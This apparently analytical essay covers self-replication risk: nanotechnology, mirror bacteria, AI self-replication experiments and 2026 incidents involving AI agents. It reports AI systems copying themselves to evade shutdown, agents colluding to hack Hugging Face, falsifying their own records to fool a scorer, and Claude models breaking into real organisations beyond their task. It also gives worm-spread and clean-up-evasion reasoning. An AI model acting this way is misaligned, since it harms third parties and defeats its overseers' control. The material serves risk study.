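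Even if Smalley was entirely right, his argument would not rule out a dangerous replicator. He allowed that a robot might be a water-based form of life, with the same limits. Such a robot could not build a laser, for example, but it would not need one to spread or kill.

### Why grey goo would have to be deliberate

Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. They preferred a nanofactory, a machine that might fit on a desk and hold a vast number of tiny tools fixed in place. People would feed it purified chemicals and electricity, and its tools would join molecules into small parts and the small parts into larger ones. Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* reproduces the paper's abstract.

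A tool that fell out of such a factory would be useless because it could not move or digest leaves or soil, would have no protective shell and might have no instructions. A designer could make the system safer by keeping the instructions on an outside computer and broadcasting them one step at a time, so that copying would stop when the broadcast did. The machine would then contain what von Neumann called a constructor, but the description would be stored elsewhere.

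Accidents could still ruin a factory's products or injure its operators, but they would not supply all the missing abilities at once, so someone would have to design grey goo on purpose. This is a good answer to the fear in Drexler's 1986 book that a simple laboratory accident could release grey goo.

Someone could want a machine to replicate in the open without wanting it to destroy the world. Freitas thought a free-living replicator might come out of experiments in artificial life, especially if researchers let designs evolve. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, worried about irresponsible hobbyists, because so many people have written and released computer viruses.

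### Where precise manufacturing stands in 2026

*Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a brief assessment by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was possible. It drew mainly on conversations with five specialists, who generally thought that some form of the technology was possible in principle. Two of them, Drexler and Phoenix, thought that a version able to change society might take only a decade if people invested heavily and agreed on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer.

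The assessment described grey goo as a distant danger that would require deliberate design. Its greater concern was that factories of this kind could cheaply produce new weapons, such as drones, or centrifuges for enriching uranium. It also reported that specialists following the field closely would be very unlikely to be surprised by sudden progress, except perhaps by a secret government project. The assessment relied heavily on Drexler's views, and its author had once worked with him, so it is weaker evidence that the technology will work than that grey goo is remote, a point on which even Drexler's critics agreed with him.

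The most relevant experiments since then come from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe building small carbon structures at chosen sites on silicon with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can position a probe above a surface to within a fraction of an atom's width.

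Future Timeline (2026) describes the tool as a molecule with two extra carbon atoms. When the microscope brings it to a prepared site, the two atoms bond to the silicon. As the tool moves away, its bond to them breaks and they stay behind. A second paper from the company, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), describes adding carbon and removing individual silicon atoms.

These results count against the sticky-fingers objection, because the tool lets go. They are weaker evidence against Smalley's point about the short list, since they cover only a few kinds of reaction. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* notes that Freitas and Merkle, who have promoted the technology for decades, are co-authors of the company's main papers. The measurements would be more convincing if an independent laboratory confirmed them, though the co-authorship is no reason to doubt them.

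Speed is a much bigger gap. In another 2026 experiment, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, an AI system used a similar microscope to arrange 37 carbon monoxide molecules on copper. The work took about 900 moves and more than 25 hours, according to Techno-Science's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*. Each move took about a minute, and a person sometimes had to repair the microscope's tip. The system only pushed molecules across a surface, which is easier than building a solid object.

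If it placed one atom a minute, Freitas's 70-million-atom replicator would take about 133 years to copy itself. He and Drexler assumed a million placements a second, 60 million times faster. Bacteria copy themselves with slower tools by using many at once. Freitas and Merkle put a bacterial ribosome's speed at roughly 15 to 40 building blocks a second, but a fast-growing bacterium has tens of thousands of ribosomes.

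Some researchers, including Drexler, expected more from a "soft" route, which uses biological molecules that fold or fit together by themselves. DNA origami, for example, folds strands of DNA into planned shapes. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports progress in both fields but continuing problems with stability, scale and manufacturing. By 2026, laboratories could place atoms and fold molecules, but they had nothing close to a machine that could build its own tools, let alone gather its own materials and energy outdoors.

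### Factories that build factories

Large machines avoid much of this difficulty because they can use ordinary mining, metalworking and electronics. In 1980 a summer study for NASA designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon. A "seed" of about 100 tonnes would land with robots to dig up the soil, extract useful materials, make parts and assemble them. The factory would run on solar power and build a second one of the same size in about a year.

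Closure is the engineering term for the share of its own parts that such a system can make. The NASA team thought the factory might achieve 90 to 96 percent closure and import the rest, such as computer chips, from Earth. If it imported 4 percent, the first copy would need 4 tonnes of imports, which is manageable. After ten doublings there would be 1,024 factories, and the next doubling would need about 4,100 tonnes in a single year. People on Earth could stop the factories by ending the deliveries.

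The last few percent are also the hardest to make. Freitas and Merkle point out that a semiconductor plant cannot manufacture itself, and that each generation of plants has cost more than the last. NASA never built the lunar factory, and no one has since built a factory that can reproduce itself without people.

Human industry as a whole comes close to full closure. Mines supply steelworks, steelworks supply machine makers, and machine makers supply mines. Together they can produce more of every part of the system, though no part can copy itself alone and people still have to do the work. Robots that could do all of that work would make the economy a self-replicating machine, without any of the chemistry that Smalley and Drexler argued about.

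In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought expected AI first to direct human workers more efficiently, which might increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. They estimated that robots and the factories that make them could double about once a year, even with present physical technology, if AI did all the planning and design. They thought very small machines might eventually double in days or weeks, partly because living things already do.

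For comparison, a world economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. A million robots that doubled every year would number more than eight billion after 13 years. The same growth would remove the production limit on drone swarms. Output would rise from 16 million drones a year, roughly what Ukraine, Russia and China could make together, to 10 billion a year in a little over nine years.

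A one-year doubling time is plausible for some kinds of factory but doubtful for the whole network. New mines often take more than a decade to open, and an advanced chip plant takes several years to build. Better planning and round-the-clock robot labour could shorten these delays, but a few slow industries would hold back the rest, even if robots could assemble more robots quickly. The estimate also assumes AI and robots that can do nearly all human work, which current systems cannot do.

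A replicating economy, unlike a replicating device that carries everything it needs, could not start growing again from one survivor. It depends on thousands of specialised sites joined by roads, power lines and ships, so destroying a few essential plants could halt it, and it would be hard to hide. But it could make almost anything, including its own defences, and its owners could change its design faster than evolution changes a microbe.

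The economy is therefore more relevant to an indifferent superintelligence, while the device is more relevant to a lone attacker, who could not build a rival economy. People seeking profit would probably have built much of the industry that a superintelligence needs before they had any reason to stop.

### Living replicators and mirror bacteria

Genetically engineered bacteria are the closest thing to a practical self-replicating device. Engineers can already change what a bacterium does, and it can already obtain energy, assemble copies of itself and control errors. Most altered bacteria compete badly outside the laboratory because they spend energy on functions that do not help them survive. Mirror bacteria might be an exception.

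Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. Nobody has made one, though chemists have made individual mirror molecules. These cannot reproduce, and they may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

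In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might detect mirror bacteria poorly or fail to destroy them. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce inside mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria would cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and that some would spread through the environment and be impossible to recall. Several of the scientists had worked towards creating mirror cells before they changed their minds.

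These bacteria would still face the limits that apply to other life. Much of their food would have the wrong handedness, so they might grow slowly. Some nutrients have no handedness, though, and they could use these as well as other bacteria do. They would be unlikely to consume the biosphere in Freitas's sense. The danger is that they could keep growing in hosts and habitats where ordinary defences would stop other germs.

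The evidence for the warning about mirror bacteria is indirect. It comes from experiments with mirror molecules and from people and animals with weakened immune systems. Some researchers suspect that immune systems would cope better than the warning suggests, or that the bacteria would starve. No one can settle this by releasing a mirror bacterium. According to the *Science* paper, making one was at least a decade away and would take a large investment, so there was time to stop before anyone had the ability.

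Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells. There was much less agreement on how far to restrict earlier steps, such as research on mirror versions of the cell's machinery, which could also help produce medicines.

Phoenix and Drexler's reassurance does not apply to mirror bacteria. A nanofactory can't live in the open unless someone adds that ability, whereas a mirror bacterium would have the abilities of the natural bacterium its makers copied. The makers might only want a cheap way to produce medicines and still create a replicator that nobody could recall.

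## Whether AI systems can copy themselves across computers

To copy itself, an AI system only has to get its files onto another computer and run them. It doesn't have to find materials and build hardware, as a self-replicating physical machine does, because people have already built billions of computers and connected them to one another.

The largest of those files holds the model's weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that developers adjust in training. A full copy of an agent also needs a harness, the program that turns the model's output into commands on a computer, and a prompt that gives the agent a task.

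### Ability, inclination and a growing population

Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and runs there without human help. In most experiments, researchers tell a system to copy itself and see how far it gets. This tests the system's ability, which is the right thing to test for a deliberate attack, because an attacker would give the same instruction. To escape on its own initiative, an AI would also have to be inclined to try.

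The evidence on whether AI models will try to copy themselves comes from artificial situations. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which over half of the models tried to replicate when they were under pressure at work and had access to a cluster of computers. It cites another in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a test in which a model works under repeated threats of termination. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that Claude agents with conflicting tasks attacked one another with such malware, but the malware was not a copy of the agents.

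A population of AI copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy before someone removes it. If the average is below one, the population dies out. If 6 percent of attempts succeed, each copy has to make about 17 attempts on average to replace itself. A laboratory test can measure the success rate, but it gives little idea of how many attempts a copy would get outside the laboratory, where people would be trying to stop it.

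### Copying to a computer that is already open

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had copied themselves. The systems used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, open-weight models that anyone can download and run. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that the Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine.

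Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 AI systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* and found that 11 could copy themselves, including one with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Each system had a command line and access to a second, simulated computer. The instruction gave the goal but not the steps, so the system had to work out how to transfer its files, install missing software, and start both the model and the agent program. A trial counted as a success only if the copy answered queries and did not depend on the original. The success rate rose from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 percent for one with 123 billion.

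OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own, stronger models could complete only a few of the subtasks that replication involves. Pan and colleagues complain that the companies did not publish enough about their harnesses for anyone to check why the results differed.

The Fudan set-up was easy in several ways. The systems followed an order, used tools that the researchers supplied, and copied themselves to a computer they were allowed to use. Much of the work was copying files, checking connections and fixing errors, which language models already did well. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a stricter standard for autonomous replication, which also requires a system to obtain its own money and computing power. Ten trials are also too few to rank the two systems, because the difference between five successes and nine could be chance.

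The group also tried harder cases. In one, a system working on an unrelated task learned that people planned to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself without being told to. This shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built for the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a secure system, setting up on new computers, and staying there for a long time. The team tested five leading models on its 86 tasks and concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many of the steps and were improving quickly. Identity checks at cloud companies were one obstacle.

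The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but it got ten tries at each task and needed to succeed only once. A model with a 7 percent chance per try would pass such a test about half the time. A real attempt would also require success at every stage, so the chances multiply. A system with a 50 percent chance at each of four stages would complete all four one time in 16.

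### Breaking into the next computer

Air and colleagues at the American nonprofit Palisade Research combined the stages in May 2026. Their agents had to break into a server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start the copy. The researchers made the server easy to attack by giving it a web application with one common flaw and no further defences.

Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models in the test copied their own weights. The commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not copy themselves, because their weights stay on the companies' servers, so these models installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

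| Model | Release | Success in runs without a refusal | Success in all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% (29 of 36) | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
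| Qwen3.6-27B | | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |

The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months and is far too large to be due to chance. Refusals lowered some of the totals substantially, but they offer little protection against a determined attacker, who can choose the model that refuses least or retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

The team also tested whether a copy could copy itself again. In a series of simulated computers, 9 percent of attempts succeeded at the second break-in and 6 percent at the third. In a separate run, the team gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy copied itself to one in Finland, and the copy in Finland copied itself to one in India. The three break-ins together took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the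 last copy was working and could have continued.

This is the clearest demonstration of a chain so far, but the researchers had made the copying easier. Every machine held the address of the next target and had a data-centre chip powerful enough to run the model. Such chips are expensive, and their owners usually guard them better than the test machines were guarded, so a copy loose on the internet would have to search much longer for a suitable host. No one was looking for the copies or trying to delete them.

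Ordinary computer worms (programs that spread by themselves) are limited to attacks that someone prepared for particular devices. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* describes the worm in a June 2026 academic paper as working out its attack to suit whatever it finds, so patching one kind of device would not stop it. The researchers ran it only on an isolated network and withheld some details to avoid helping attackers.

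### Anthropic's television boxes

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study of whether a self-replicating model could run on the cheap, poorly protected devices in people's homes, which far outnumber data-centre chips. The company divided replication into five steps: find a device, gain permission to run programs on it, transfer the model, start the model, and repeat the process from that device. It then tested parts of the sequence separately.

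Researchers tested whether such devices could run a model at all. The fullest press account, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, reports that they spread Google's Gemma4-26B over 15 unbranded Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, so a 500-word page would take nearly half an hour.

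Another experiment tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, could set up a model on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, from hobbyists' circuit boards to data-centre processors. When each generation passed its notes to the next, the success rate rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent, according to Centrum.cz. The notes could therefore help later copies without any change to their weights.

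The third experiment tested spread across a network. The researchers set up eight simulated Android devices, each with a maintenance connection that needed no password. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test could finish the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

But GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server throughout. On each device it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about one-ninetieth its size. The installed models could not reproduce in von Neumann's sense, since none of the small models Anthropic tested could have repeated the process alone. A defender could also have stopped the process by switching off the server.

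So far, then, the only models that can do the job are too big for the devices. If GLM-5.2 needed memory in proportion to Gemma's, one copy would take up about 430 television boxes and would probably run far more slowly than Gemma did. Anthropic acknowledged this gap. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the company also did not demonstrate autonomous replication through commercial data centres.

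### Whether the end-of-2026 forecast is on course

Anthropic projected that a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer could reach the level needed to copy itself across computers by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate. Replicators small enough for household devices would follow soon afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

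The projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score for general ability. A small model could match GLM-5.2's score and still be worse at this task, which requires a long series of steps without a fatal mistake. The projection also leaves out speed. A 30-billion-parameter model would still not fit on one cheap computer, and Gemma was so slow because it was spread over several.

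Palisade's results give some independent support. Two of the models it tested are successive versions with 35 billion parameters each. The older one gained full control of the target in 36 percent of runs and the newer one in 81 percent. The newer one also completed a copy in 13 percent of runs and the older one in none, but a difference that small could be chance.

Whether small models have already reached the forecast level depends on the hardware. By May, Qwen3.6-27B was copying itself on data-centre chips in a third of the runs where it did not refuse, but by October no model of that size had completed Anthropic's sequence on household devices. Two months before the forecast period ended, Bonifacic (2026) treated such replicators as still to come in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, which also reports a later estimate of summer 2027.

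### Why some security experts are unimpressed

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. He called Anthropic's post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells closed models and the warning concerns competing open-weight models. Still, its researchers published the results that count against an imminent threat, and Martin's summary leaves out the spread across eight devices.

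Bonifacic's article argues that the threat is less novel than it seems. The doubters in it include Michael Bailey, who co-wrote the main academic study of an earlier outbreak called Mirai. Mirai was a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. In 2016 it spread to as many as 600,000 cameras, routers and other devices, mostly by trying factory passwords. It had no AI and initially doubled about every 75 minutes, whereas Anthropic expects its replicator to double over days.

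An attacker who wants a botnet therefore has little reason to use a model when a small program works so much faster. The AI would be more useful where the small program fails, on devices its author never anticipated. Tom's Hardware suggests that a hybrid could use ordinary code for routine work and use a model only when something unexpected happens. That seems more likely in the near term than a worm made of model weights, but if the model ran on one server, defenders would again have a single place to shut down.

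Others doubt that models are small enough to move efficiently, because sending many gigabytes to every new host would take time and attract attention. A copy could instead download its weights from a public website, and in Palisade's tests some agents did this without the researchers suggesting it.

An agent may not need to move model weights to spread. *personality self replicators*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that in systems such as OpenClaw, a set of text files of about 50 kilobytes distinguishes one agent from another. GLM-5.2's weights take up at least 20 million times as much space. Such an agent could spread by copying its text files and connecting them to a model that someone else runs. It would be very easy to copy, but the company running the model could cut it off.

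Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, took Anthropic's warning more seriously. He worried that a worm could improvise ways to hijack devices and that there might be no single place to shut it down. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider after the summer's incidents with rogue agents. But she said nobody yet knew how likely it was (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026).

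### Whether a slow replicator could outrun a clean-up

A replicator that takes days to double gives defenders time to remove copies. Anthropic estimated that, at the speed of the television boxes, setting up one new copy would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B.

NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports that Anthropic's researchers cited figures from the Mirai malware for how quickly infections can be cleaned up. When internet providers quarantined infected homes, 92 percent of infections were gone in 14 days, compared with 74 percent when nobody notified the customers. The 74 percent was probably in large part because restarting a device removed Mirai.

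Suppose that a clean-up removes the same share of the remaining infections each day. If 8 percent are left after 14 days, half of them disappear every 3.8 days. If 26 percent are left, half disappear every 7.2 days. Let T be the doubling time without a clean-up and H the time in which a clean-up halves the infections. Starting from one copy, the number after a time t is

N = 2^(t/T − t/H)

The population grows only if T is shorter than H. Taking the set-up time as T gives these results:

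| Model and set-up time | No clean-up | No notice to customers | Quarantine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 28 hours | Doubles in 1.2 days | Doubles in 1.4 days | Doubles in 1.7 days |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 51 hours | Doubles in 2.1 days | Doubles in 3 days | Doubles in 4.8 days |
| Gemma4-26B, 71 hours | Doubles in 3 days | Doubles in 5 days | Doubles in 13 days |
| Gemma4-26B, 150 hours | Doubles in 6.3 days | Doubles in 47 days | Halves in 10 days |

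So slowness alone would not stop the smaller model from spreading, even against a quarantine that worked as well as the one against Mirai. But the table's assumptions favor the replicator: every attempt works, there is always another weak device to attack, and each copy occupies a single device.

The last assumption is badly wrong for Gemma, which needed 15 boxes. If a quarantine removes half of all infected boxes every 3.8 days, half of the 15-box groups will lose at least one box within about six hours. A group that stopped working whenever it lost a box would almost never last the 71 hours it needs to make another copy. To spread, Gemma would have to keep spare boxes and replace lost ones while running. But many internet providers do not quarantine customers, and a replicator that survived restarts would be harder to remove than Mirai was.

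AI agents could spread faster than Tom's Hardware's estimate suggests, because each new copy could also make copies. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take one agent about 6,300 years, even at 28 hours per device. But two million devices could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma, and a single copy would reach that number in 17 doublings. With no failures and no clean-up, this would take 50 to 106 days.

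### How good the evidence is

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the research on eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. They asked whether each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it, and had results that would apply outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", a lower grade than the evidence on strategic deception received. Only two of the 19 studies they reviewed dealt with replication, and those two had conflicting results.

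The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not probability. It is out of date for current systems because the review covers models only up to mid-2025. Palisade's tests would strengthen the case that AI systems can copy themselves across computers, but they would do little to answer the objection that laboratory results may not carry over to the real world.

That objection may be impossible to meet responsibly. The only conclusive test of whether a replicator can survive on the open internet is to release one, which nobody should do, just as nobody should release a mirror bacterium to see whether it spreads. Uuk and colleagues recognise this limit and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't prove AI systems lack the ability.

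### What a software replicator could do

Botnet operators already use hijacked devices to send spam, spread other malware and flood websites with traffic until they fail. An AI replicator could do the same, and also search the devices and networks it entered for passwords, private data or more powerful computers. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the researchers on other forms a replicator might take, such as a model that breaks into data centres or one that tricks people into paying for its computing.

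The botnet of television boxes would add little computing power. Anthropic used Kimwolf, a real botnet of over two million devices, as its model and estimated that a botnet of that size would do about as much work as 40 Nvidia H100 chips, which anyone could have rented in 2025 for roughly $100 an hour. The botnet's advantage is that no cloud company could cut off access to it, which would matter a great deal to an AI trying to avoid shutdown.

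Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might take over "the entire internet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* reports. For comparison, the NotPetya worm of 2017 caused about $10 billion of damage by the usual estimate. Western governments blamed Russia's armed forces for the worm, which was aimed at Ukraine but spread around the world and hit Russian companies too. States have therefore already released self-replicating software they could not control, which makes it harder to believe they would never take the same risk with other self-replicating weapons.

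A cyberattack can also kill people, for example by shutting down hospitals or power stations. But copying software is very different from making physical weapons, because a software replicator only installs von Neumann's description in computers that people have already built. Its numbers can therefore never exceed the number of computers it can enter and run on. Growing from one device to Kimwolf's two million takes only 21 doublings, whereas Freitas's replicators would have had enough material for 109.

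A software replicator also depends on people, who keep the computers it runs on working and can erase or unplug an infected one. If it killed most people, it would soon stop working. That makes it a poor weapon for someone who wants to kill everyone, unless it can gain control of something more dangerous, such as a weapons system or a laboratory that makes germs to order.

An indifferent superintelligence would face the same limit until robots ran the mines, factories and power stations. It could then gain control of the machines that build other machines by breaking into the robots' computers.

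## Whether AI systems behave with hostility or indifference

Most of the replication tests measured ability, so they provide little evidence of how a system would treat people while pursuing another task. The best evidence comes from models that became hostile after small changes in training, and from AI agents that broke into real organisations in 2026 and left long written records of their reasoning.

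### What would count as evidence

Here, a system's motive means whatever best predicts when it will do harm. Only a hostile AI has a reason to hurt people when doing so does not help with its task. An experimenter could therefore distinguish the possible motives by varying whether harm helps with the task and whether the victims are real.

| Disposition | Harm does not help | Harm helps, victims fictional | Harm helps, victims real |
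| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile | Does harm | May go ahead | Does harm |
| Indifferent | Does no harm, except by accident | Goes ahead | Goes ahead just as often |
| Concerned for people | Does no harm | May go ahead | Stops, even if the task fails |
| Merely obedient | Follows its instructions | Follows its instructions | Follows its instructions |

A model that avoids a harmful action because a rule forbids it looks the same as one that avoids it out of concern for the victims. Testers can tell the two apart by removing the rule while keeping the potential victims in the scenario. A model's actions are also better evidence of its attitude than its words, since it can write a villain's speech for a novelist without being hostile, or write a kind remark while deleting someone's files.

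### Models that turned hostile

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported, in a study later published in *Nature*, that training language models on insecure computer code made them voice hostile views on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers took models that already had safety training and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a narrow set of examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws. According to the follow-up paper *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also responded toxically to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

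Two control conditions help to explain why fine-tuning on insecure code made models hostile. Models did not become hostile when fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The educational examples contained flawed code too, so the flaws alone cannot be the cause. Most likely, the models generalised from examples in which an assistant acted against the user by adding security holes to the user's program without disclosing them.

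Hostile remarks in reply to an ordinary question do not help with any task, so the behaviour resembles hostility more than indifference. But the evidence is mostly what the models wrote. It does not establish that they had a lasting goal of hurting people or would have given anything up to do so.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the effect as an erosion of safety training. If that is right, the fine-tuning may only have weakened the training that kept models from imitating the worst of what they had read, without adding a new aim. But the content of the examples must also matter, because fine-tuning on secure code did not have the same effect. On either explanation, developers could accidentally make a model hostile, and a malicious person could use the same method on purpose.

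A simpler route to hostility is a sign error like the one at OpenAI in 2019, which made a language model optimise for the worst-rated text. If training is meant to maximise a rating, R, a stray minus sign makes it maximise −R instead, which favours the outputs that people like least. A more accurate measure of what people want makes the reversed goal more accurate at picking out what they don't want. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no particular reason to choose outcomes that people hate, but an AI with reversed human values would seek them out. Work on giving AI systems good values therefore carries a small risk of producing hostile ones. The mistake is at least easy to see in a model that only produces text.

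### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another and set up a message board.

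METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents went on to use the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached some of its private data. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, identifies the main attacker as an internal OpenAI model and attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to another, GPT-5.6 Sol.

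METR used an AI system to classify the reasons that 100 agents wrote down when they joined the attack, around the busiest hour for joining. Most agents had several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| To learn about the test's automatic scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or other agents' records | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
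| To look around for anything useful | 44 |
| To carry out a job from another agent, or a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

For about 60 agents, the main reason was to understand the scorer. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail, but none of the categories is a wish to do damage.

The agents may not have needed the attack to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to work out the correct flags. They kept going because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also inspect how they had obtained the flags. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not using any such check, so submitting the flags would have been enough. But the agents did harm because they expected it to help them with the test, which is what indifference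 predicts.

The agents also understood what they were permitted to do. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third continued to use stolen access but would not delete or reboot the company's machines. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), although the agent that objected had probably joined in the hacking.

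Such misgivings rarely changed what the agents did. METR searched about 1,300 records for agents that thought of alerting a human and found at most six, none of which tried to do so.

The agents treated one another much better. Some risked or deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One agent, while deciding whether to wreck its own task, wrote, "We should obey collective." This does not fit the simplest picture of an indifferent AI, in which each system pursues only its own goal. Shared interests explain part of this behaviour, since the agents wanted to defeat the same scorer. Those that thought they had already disqualified themselves also had little to lose. But some gave up a large remaining budget to help the group. They seldom showed similar restraint towards the people whose systems they were attacking.

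The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the records contain faked output, although all the fakes METR noticed were small tests. According to their written reasoning, the agents did this to fool the automatic scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. Greenblatt's example of the most severe cases is an agent that submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

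The investigation had serious limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They could not question the main model, and they might have missed more sophisticated fakery. They had also agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

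Anthropic later tested one possible cause, reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to do more reward hacking, then put this version and eight ordinary Claude models through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The version trained to reward hack attacked in 38 percent of runs, and the ordinary models never did. As with the insecure code, bad behavior learned in one setting spread to others. This result, though, looks like indifference, because the attack was the only way to complete the task.

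METR had already recorded 44 cases in which agents from leading developers went against what users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Anthropic's models in real organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a fictional target and find a flag. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the testers had left a connection open by mistake.

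| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside machine and read one person's personal information | Almost always described the machine as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, took user data and deleted an account | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
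| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away |
| Internal research model | Broke into another organisation's systems after its own target shut down | Decided that the whole internet was a replica, later recognised a real company and stopped |

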